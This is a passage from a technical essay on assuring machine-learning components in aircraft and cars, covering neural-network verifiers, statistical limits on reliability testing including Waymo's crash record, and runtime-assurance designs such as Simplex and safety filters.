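Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One new tool did so 955 times, mainly because of a late bug, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner. Its answers may be right, but the benchmark is a weak check on false proofs because its designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. An assessor who relies on a verifier therefore also needs evidence that the verifier is reliable. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof with its verdict, so that a separate program can check the reasoning.

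Rounding also complicates a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs with a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues warn that an output very close to the limit can change from pass to fail depending on the software and processor that run the network. For an aircraft or a car, the proof would have to cover the onboard computer's arithmetic or leave enough margin for rounding differences.

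### Requirements that cannot be written over pixels

Faster solvers do not help if nobody can write down the property to be proved. The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "advise a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left" can be written as a short list of inequalities. "Detect every pedestrian" cannot be translated this way, because an engineer would have to define, in terms of pixel values, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A formula that did this reliably would itself be a pedestrian detector, leaving little reason to train a network.

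This problem is separate from the difficulty of defining a pedestrian in words, which Salay and Czarnecki raised. Even if everyone agreed on which photographs show a pedestrian, nobody could turn that agreement into inequalities for a verifier. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects and the relations between them, whereas a perception network receives pixels.

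Slides published by the Topos Institute break the problem into three proofs: that the network has a certain property over its numerical inputs, that this property implies one stated in real-world terms, and that the real-world property makes the whole system safe in its environment. Interactive proof tools can handle the third, but the slides show only question marks for the second, which connects numbers to the real world.

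Engineers who need a requirement for a perception network therefore tend to write a statistical one. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel examine a hypothetical system that reads airport signs from an aircraft's camera. Some of its requirements are precise, such as processing an image within 100 milliseconds and recognising a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high. The central requirement is an "average precision" above 95 per cent on a dataset. They define this as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs, which is more often called recall and does not count false alarms.

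That requirement allows the network to miss almost one sign in 20, and it does not specify which ones. Engineers can test whether the network meets it, but they have no set of inputs over which to prove that it does. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training data as part of the requirements and reviewed it for accuracy and consistency. The final synthetic dataset had 500 images of four airports, captured in a flight simulator, and they added about 50 real frames. They argued that this approach could satisfy the objectives for level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and that higher levels would need further measures.

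### What verifiers can prove about perception

The usual substitute is *local robustness*. The engineer takes one image that the network labels correctly and uses a verifier to try to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount δ. This property is easy to state over pixels, and verifiers are getting better at proving it. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such properties for a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Each property required at least one of the detector's boxes to still identify the same object.

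However, the guarantee applies only to the chosen image and its near copies, and a photo of a new pedestrian in a different coat is not a near copy of anything in the test set. It also shows only that the answer is stable, so a network that consistently overlooks a person in a wheelchair can still be robust.

Training for local robustness can also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that researchers trained to be provable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct label for 66.0 per cent when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range. Another network, trained for changes of 8/255, which are still hard for a person to notice, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly and was provably correct for 35.5 per cent.

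A model of the camera allows more meaningful changes than letting every pixel vary independently, because it describes how the image changes when something physical changes. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a robot's camera would see after a small movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and a real robot's camera moves much further than that between frames.

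Other benchmarks replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. In one, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces the image for the steering network. Engineers join the two networks and verify them as one, so the inputs have physical meaning again and the requirement is easy to write. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. Another benchmark generates images of a vehicle at a given distance and checks whether the estimated distance matches. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12.

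This approach gets closest to a real perception requirement, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. Nobody has proved that those include what a real camera sees, with dirt on the lens or an unusual shadow across the taxiway, so the link between the numbers and the real world is still missing.

*Closed-loop verification* examines how a vehicle behaves in response to a network's output. It combines the network with equations for the vehicle's motion and calculates every state the vehicle could reach. This can prove, for instance, that a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. Katz and colleagues had proved only that the advisories were suitable, without covering the resulting movement.

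The current examples are small. One 2026 benchmark tests whether a learned controller keeps a drone stable. The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves rather like energy. If it falls whenever the drone moves, the drone settles down. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs, but the controller network has only 275 parameters, and another small network approximates the drone's motion. A second benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables and requires the property to hold throughout a bounded set of states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, and half the answers were counterexamples.

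Such proofs normally assume that the controller receives the vehicle's exact state, or an estimate within a fixed error. In the example, engineers could prove that a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes early enough at 19 metres if the distance measurement is never wrong by more than 1 metre, but they could not prove that the camera network reports a distance for every pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into a contract between the perception network and the rest of the system. The contract records what the proof depends on, but engineers must still use statistical testing to find out how often the assumption holds.

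### AI-written proofs of conventional software

Hand-written code has also faced a practical limit on how complex it can be and still be verified. DO-178C relies mainly on reviews and tests, partly because full mathematical proofs were expensive. The best-known example of such a proof is the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the verification work at about 22 person-years, or more than two person-years per thousand lines.

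The proofs were also much longer than the program. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the complete development was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of re-verification. The same paper cites evidence that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. Because proofs took so much work, only small and stable programs were worth proving.

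AI agents have considerably reduced the work of writing such proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Agents running on Claude Code wrote much of the proof in Rocq, another language for computer-checked proofs. The proof covers the compiled program down to its individual bytes and took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem.

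| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of program | About 9,300 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Size of proof development | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Reported effort | About 22 person-years | 102 days |

The comparison is rough. The xv6 figure seems to be elapsed time, while the seL4 figure counts labour, and the two teams proved different things about different kernels. The xv6 team also had to design the overall method and the main specifications, and its instructions to the agents were about three times as long as its paper. Even so, the difference is too large for the counting methods to explain.

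The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of code, compared with roughly 20 for seL4, and nobody is likely to read it all. That matters less than it would for an ordinary document, because Rocq rejects any step that does not follow. People still need to read the final theorem, its assumptions and the definitions it uses. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel, and an error in the formal description of the processor. A proof that relied on such an error could have passed every check and still been wrong about the real machine.

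Other researchers are applying language models to seL4 itself. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a model that writes a complete proof from a theorem and the surrounding definitions, which Isabelle accepts or rejects. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presents a system that can use Isabelle's automatic proof tools. The paper reports that a single step in one part of seL4 can take more than a minute to process, so computing time may become a constraint as people do less of the work.

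AI can write both the proof and the verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a network verifier, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition with 97 per cent of the winner's score, and had no wrong answers on record. A separate program can check an xv6 proof, but Vibecheck's verdicts do not yet come with proofs that can be checked this way.

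The limit on how much hand-written software can be verified is rising quickly. A verified monitor or fallback for a learned component may no longer have to be tiny, and engineers may be able to change it without another person-year of proof work. The evidence so far comes from operating-system kernels. Control software is often shorter, but its proofs also need a model of the physical vehicle, and AI does not remove the risk that this model is wrong.

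More can now be proved about learned components too, but only where their inputs have a clear physical meaning. An AI agent cannot prove that a neural network detects every pedestrian in camera images until someone defines that requirement in terms of the network's inputs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could help by drafting specifications and identifying missing assumptions. Engineers would then need to check each draft against the system's requirements and observed behaviour, and for perception that check again depends on examples.

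## How much can testing and operating experience show?

Engineers can count a pedestrian detector's failures as long as they can recognise one, even though nobody can write the requirement in terms of its inputs that they would need for a proof. This suggests another meaning of "verifiable", in which a component is acceptable once measurements show that it fails rarely enough, whatever is inside it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, take this view of neural networks in aircraft. They "choose not to open the AI black box" and judge it by its performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. How much this approach can show depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

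### The rule of three

Suppose a component has the same small probability *p* of failing in every hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability of *n* hours without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If *p* were large, a long record without failures would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the largest plausible *p*, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

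The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* per hour after *n* hours without a failure. After 1,000 such hours, the component might still fail as often as once every 333 hours. Its true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 hours is too short to establish that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* per hour.

Applied to the usual aviation targets, the rule gives these test times:

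| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 1,000 units running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (level C) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (level B) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (level A) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A fleet can therefore supply enough evidence for the level C target, but not for level A.

### Why shortcuts do not reach the strictest targets

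NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show the reliability that flight controls need. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in about 10¹⁰ hours. If ten copies of a system that met this target ran at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take about 114 years.

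Developers normally fix each fault they find, so they might try to shorten the test by extrapolating from the improvement so far. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to get there, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

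Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

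Testers also need very long tests to confirm that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Developers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the real one.

Faster testing works for programs that rarely act. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days for a program that makes one decision a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control program makes ten or more decisions every second, so its tests would have to run much faster than real time to gain anything. Modern simulators can do this on many processors at once. With 100,000 processors, each running at ten times real speed, three billion hours would take about four months. But the result would describe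 the simulated world, and nobody could show that the simulation contained the situations that cause a failure once in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli concluded that industry must either relax the reliability requirement or give up measuring whether software meets it. Aviation kept the requirement and relies on a strict development process instead of measurement. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also found that claims of software reliability are scientifically justified only at relatively modest levels.

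Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, partly disagrees. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This fits the arithmetic, which rules out measurement at 10⁻⁹ but not at 10⁻⁵.

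### Waymo's driving record

Human drivers crash often enough that a driverless fleet can show a measurably lower crash rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. They had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, instead of about 58.

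Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods that its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo counts crashes from the reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires from operators of driverless cars, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The analysis includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, but it leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data also leave out vehicles that had no contact.

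Waymo compares its taxis with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It makes two main adjustments to the human crash rate. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach police records. Without the second adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

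The benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, according to the analysis, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The percentage reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human rate is higher there, so the size of that reduction depends on how well Waymo estimated the human rate.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compares Waymo's record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, and there were 81 per cent fewer injury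 crashes. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police.

Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a standard, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. It cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Injury claims were 90 per cent lower for Waymo's cars, so the age of the average human-driven car explains little of Waymo's safety advantage.

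Other critics question how far the results extend. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the US insurers' association NAMIC wants claims data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently. IIHS adds that operators do not have to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

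The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on these streets is strong. Two analyses with different methods agree, and the difference is too large for the known biases to explain. This evidence does not automatically apply to snow, unmapped roads or freeways.

### What the mileage can say about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles.

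By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles, without a death to show that its rate is no higher than the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its mileage would support the claim only if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars. With one death, the upper bound would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the average. The required mileage also depends on the benchmark. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months, which would require 268 million.

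The national rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis. It includes freeways and rural roads, which Waymo's analysis does not cover. It counts each death once even when two vehicles were involved, whereas Waymo's method would count any fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates, and it does not report deaths separately.

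Demonstrating a modest improvement would take much longer. Over 5 billion miles, average drivers would cause about 55 deaths, and a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would cause about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by about 7 in either direction through chance alone, so even 5 billion miles would barely be enough to tell the two apart.

The serious-injury figures provide indirect evidence about deaths. Crashes that seriously injure people resemble those that kill them, so a reduction from 58 to about 3 makes a higher death rate unlikely. But a fault that caused only very rare, very severe crashes would hardly affect the injury count. The driving record is also far short of the three billion hours needed for the strictest aviation target. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 9 million hours, so reaching that total would take more than 300 times as much driving.

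### What can invalidate a good record

The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble the test. The *National Academies* report describes several ways this can fail, all known as distribution shift. Training data may not cover all of the operational design domain, or may come from a simulator that differs from reality. The mix of situations can also change. The report says training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become more common. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may therefore do worse at a hospital with different patients.

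Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall reduction would probably be smaller in a service area with more rear-end crashes and fewer intersection crashes, even with the same software.

The hours or miles must also be independent. Miles driven by a thousand cars on the same sunny streets provide less information than the same number of miles spread over many places and seasons. The cars also share the weaknesses of the software they all run. A power cut that put out every traffic light in a city could expose the same fault in hundreds of cars within minutes, after years in which the fault never appeared.

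The third assumption is that the component stays the same. Engineers who change one rule in a hand-written program can trace which functions it affects and retest those, but retraining a network can alter every weight, and nobody can trace which situations the new weights affect. Strictly, the retrained model is a different component, so its record starts at zero hours.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases because each release alone would have too little data. Earlier research on safety features such as automatic emergency braking likewise pooled data from different manufacturers' systems. The pooled record is therefore better evidence about how the company develops and approves software than about the version now on the road. It applies to a new release if the company keeps using the same process and that process reliably catches regressions. Waymo tests each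 release against acceptance criteria before deployment, and says it uses this process, not the crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

A new release can quickly build its own record on common crashes. In 5 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives within weeks, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and a release as good as its predecessors would have about 3, so a serious general decline would soon show up. Over the same distance, average drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths, so a release is likely to be replaced long before anyone can measure its death rate. The National Academies say that systems in the open world must keep adapting as they meet new kinds of objects. Each update may make the system safer, but it also makes the earlier statistics less relevant to it.

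### Evidence before deployment

A component with no operating record needs evidence from data. *Generalisation bounds* are mathematical limits on how often a model will be wrong about new examples, given its errors on examples it has already seen. In a simple version, training chooses one of *M* possible networks using *n* independent examples. With 95 per cent confidence,

true error rate ≤ error rate on the training examples + √((ln *M* + 3)/(2*n*))

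The bound includes *M* because training that chooses among many networks can find one that fits the examples by luck. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2 to the power of 32 million possibilities, so ln *M* is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the last term is about 10.5, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below 1,050 per cent, which is useless. Tighter bounds exist, but for large networks they usually remain far above the error rates measured in tests.

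Testing on images not used in training gives a much tighter bound. There is then only one network to assess, so *M* is 1 and ln *M* is zero. With 10,000 such images, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. If the network makes no errors, the rule of three puts the true error rate at no more than 0.03 per cent.

This works only if the developers have not used the test images to improve the network. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate certification team keep the images and return only the evaluation results. Developers can still learn from those results, so if they submit many versions and keep the best, they may gradually fit the network to the hidden images.

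The images must also represent the operational design domain. If ten conditions, such as weather, time of day and runway type, each have five settings, there are almost 10 million combinations. No dataset can include them all, so, as the National Academies point out, safety depends on the network producing sensible outputs between the examples. Durand and colleagues propose checking coverage with an indicator developed for the FAA, but they say it has so far been limited to a single neuron with no activation function, which amounts to fitting a straight line or plane.

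Engineers can also try to detect inputs unlike the training data (*out-of-domain detection*). A detector usually compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of familiar images. However, a network learns to represent only what helped with its training task. The National Academies mention a network that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If a new object differs only in ways the network never needed to represent, its representation resembles those of familiar objects, and the detector misses it.

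EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, managed a two-year project called MLEAP on these problems. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied how to show that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust. They evaluated methods on complex aviation examples, identified some methods and tools, and proposed a general development pipeline. The pipeline follows EASA's W-shaped process, in which engineers first train and verify a model and then verify its implementation on the target hardware. The project therefore found a practicable way to organise the evidence, with tools for parts of the work, but no formula for deriving a guaranteed failure rate from a dataset.

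### A statistical test of a runway detector

Durand and colleagues tried to estimate the failure rate of a neural network that helps an aircraft land. Two of them worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and the third at Stanford University. The network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image, and conventional software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. Under the safety analysis, the network was classified as level C and could fail at most once in 10,000 approaches.

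They trained the network on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones. The training images included every runway where the company's aircraft were expected to land, so the network would already have seen any runway it met in service. They called this "healthy" overfitting. The certification set had 3,488 images from only nine flights. Images from one approach share the same weather, light and runway, so the set provides much less evidence than 3,488 independent images would. Even that many independent images, with no errors, would support an upper bound on the error rate of only about 1 in 1,160.

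Random testing would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. The researchers instead used a *statistical verifier*, which chooses the simulated approaches that will reveal the most. For this example, they varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. After each round of tests, the verifier fits a simple model that predicts where the detector will fail, then tests more combinations of distance and angle near the boundary between success and failure. Finally, it weights the predicted failures by how often each combination should occur in service.

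The researchers deliberately stopped after 33 rounds to illustrate what a developer could do next. At that point, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the limit. The method needs few tests because it assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so it could miss a small, isolated group of failures. The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulator is and does not account for conditions that the researchers held constant. They recommend checking the predicted boundary with real flights.

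A developer could improve the network in the regions where it failed, or restrict its use. In this example, Durand and colleagues say that switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway could bring it within the limit. Because the test results suggested that restriction, the developer would need new data to confirm it. The restriction is easy to enforce because the aircraft can estimate its distance from satellite navigation without the network. If the detector failed mainly in haze or low sun, a restriction would be harder to enforce, because the aircraft would have to recognise those conditions, possibly with another learned component.

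## How can a simple verified component keep a learned one within safe limits?

Runtime assurance applies the idea behind the runway detector's distance limit to all of a vehicle's behaviour. Engineers leave the learned component unverified and add simpler parts that they can verify. A monitor checks each command the learned component proposes, and a *fallback* takes control when the monitor rejects one. The fallback may be a second controller or a single action, such as braking to a stop.

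### The Simplex architecture

Many of these designs descend from Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s to make conventional control software safer to upgrade. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote did not help. When engineers upgraded only one computer, the other two outvoted it, so even a good upgrade had no effect. Upgrading two let the new software win the vote even if it had a bug.

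Simplex gives the old and new software different jobs. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has verified it. Today it could be a neural network.
- The *baseline controller* is the fallback. It performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine within its safety limits.
- The *decision module*, which engineers also verify, checks the state of the machine at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands to use.

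Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to explain why the decision module does not have to work out whether a command is correct. A computer can check that a list is in order in a single pass, so it can run a fast unverified sorting program, check the answer, and fall back on a slow verified program if the answer is wrong or late. A steering command often has no correct answer to check against, but the decision module can still accept it as long as the fallback could keep the machine safe afterwards.

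Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to change the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

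### When the fallback can still recover

A machine can be within its safety limits and still be certain to break them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to keep the car inside the *recoverable set*, which contains only states from which the fallback can keep the car safe from then on.

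For the example car, the state is its speed *v* and the gap *g* to a stationary obstacle. A state is recoverable if the gap is at least the stopping distance. If the fallback acts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, that means

*g* ≥ 0.2*v* + *v*²/12

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres.

The learned controller keeps control until the next check, so the decision module must calculate whether the car will still be able to stop at that point. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres. If the learned controller's command is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the gap at the next check would be 38.0 metres, but the car would then need 38.4 metres to stop. The decision module rejects the command, even though the car could still stop now. Holding the speed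 would also leave a gap of 38.0 metres, but the car would need only 37.3 metres to stop, so the module would allow that command. At the next check, holding the speed again would leave a gap of 36 metres, which is too short, so the fallback takes over and stops the car with about 0.7 metres to spare.

So far the monitor has known about the obstacle. Suppose that it always detects obstacles at 60 metres but may miss those further away. An obstacle could then appear at 60 metres at any moment, so the car must always be able to stop within that distance:

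0.2*v* + *v*²/12 = 60, which gives *v* ≈ 25.7 metres per second

The speed limit is about 92 km/h, and the decision module has to enforce it even on an empty road. The car must be able to brake at the assumed rate throughout its operational design domain. If the domain includes wet roads on which the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 21.1 metres per second, or 76 km/h.

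### The safety argument

The proof that the car never hits an obstacle is an induction over time steps:

1. The car starts in a recoverable state, for example parked.
2. Suppose the car is in a recoverable state at some check. The decision module calculates the state that the proposed command would produce by the next check. If that state is recoverable, the command goes ahead.
3. Otherwise the fallback takes over. It could keep the car safe from the current state, so it can still do so one step later, when it has already carried out part of the stop.
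4. Either way, the car is in a recoverable state at the next check. The same reasoning applies to the check after that, and to every later one.

The car has not hit anything in any recoverable state, so it never does. (The calculation also has to cover the motion between checks.)

The proof in these four steps does not depend on the learned controller's size, training data or accuracy. Engineers could replace the controller with a random number generator and the car would still avoid the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the learned controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A Simplex guarantee therefore still holds after a network is retrained, although the network's earlier statistical record no longer applies. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under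 Partial Observation*, show more generally that a guarantee survives any replacement of the learned part if the learned part cannot bypass the monitor and if every action the monitor would accept is safe, not just the one proposed.

Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the learned controller, and they present runtime assurance as a supplement to that confidence. The proof also assumes that the equations accurately describe the car's motion, that the monitor has the correct speed and gap, and that the fallback gets the processor time it needs.

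### Checking a plan instead of verifying the fallback

Verifying a fallback is simple when it only has to brake in a straight line. It is much harder when 15 aircraft are converging on the same point. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for a verified baseline controller by checking a specific plan during operation. In their design, each time step works as follows:

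1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, extends the command into a complete plan. For a car, the plan might be to accelerate for one step, then brake to a stop and stay there.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If it is safe from start to finish, it replaces the plan in memory. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the earlier plan stays.
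4. The decision module carries out the next command of the plan in memory.

The plan in memory is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it, so by induction the system always has a safe plan. This holds even if both controllers produce wrong outputs, late outputs or none at all.

Every plan has to end in something the system can continue indefinitely. A car's plan can end with the car parked, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its plan might end in a circle that no other aircraft crosses.

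A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem, but the advanced controller would never have control. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: it never proposes a command that rules out a safe plan, the second controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

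In a simulation that tested the design, 15 F-16 fighters crossed a circle while neural networks proposed their commands. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, all 15 crossed in a roundabout-like pattern, staying at least 1,500 feet apart. This result supports the logic of the design, but a simulation cannot show that the decision module's equations match the behavior of a real F-16.

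Black-Box Simplex requires more computation from the decision module, which has to simulate a whole plan within each time step. If wind or other disturbances make the outcome uncertain, the module has to calculate every state the system might reach. The approach is practical only where these calculations can finish within the time step.

### Several controllers under contract

A vehicle usually has several controllers, such as one that chooses destinations and another that steers. If each has its own Simplex arrangement, the whole system may fail even when every part works. But analysing every combination of advanced and baseline controllers quickly becomes impractical, because ten pairs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

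*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses *assume-guarantee contracts* to split up the proof. A contract lists what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If one component guarantees a result assuming that a second behaves in a certain way, and the second guarantees that behavior unconditionally, the two together guarantee the result.

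Their example is a small ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, its planner sends it back to the last power station. When it must turn back depends on how much energy the return journey will take, and the steering component guarantees that this is no more than the rover has used since leaving the station. If the rover left with 100 units, the planner must turn it back before it has used 50, with a margin for what it might use before the next check.

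Only the baseline steering controller meets that energy limit, so the steering component must switch to it at the same time as the planner switches to its own fallback. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching*, and two independent Simplex arrangements would not do it. The researchers proved that the rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle. Their model treats the controllers' computing time as negligible, so a real rover would need an extra margin for it.

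### Filters that intervene gradually

A Simplex fallback takes over completely and often abruptly. A *safety filter* changes the proposed command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is zero or positive when the state is recoverable and negative when it is not. The filter does not let *h* fall too fast:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

The designer chooses the constant α. The value of *h* may fall quickly while it is large but must not fall once it reaches zero, so the system cannot leave the recoverable set.

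For the example car, if we ignore the 0.2-second delay, *h* = *g* − *v*²/12 is the spare distance after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at *u* metres per second squared, *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *u*/6). With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.15*h* − 6:

| Gap to obstacle | Spare distance *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
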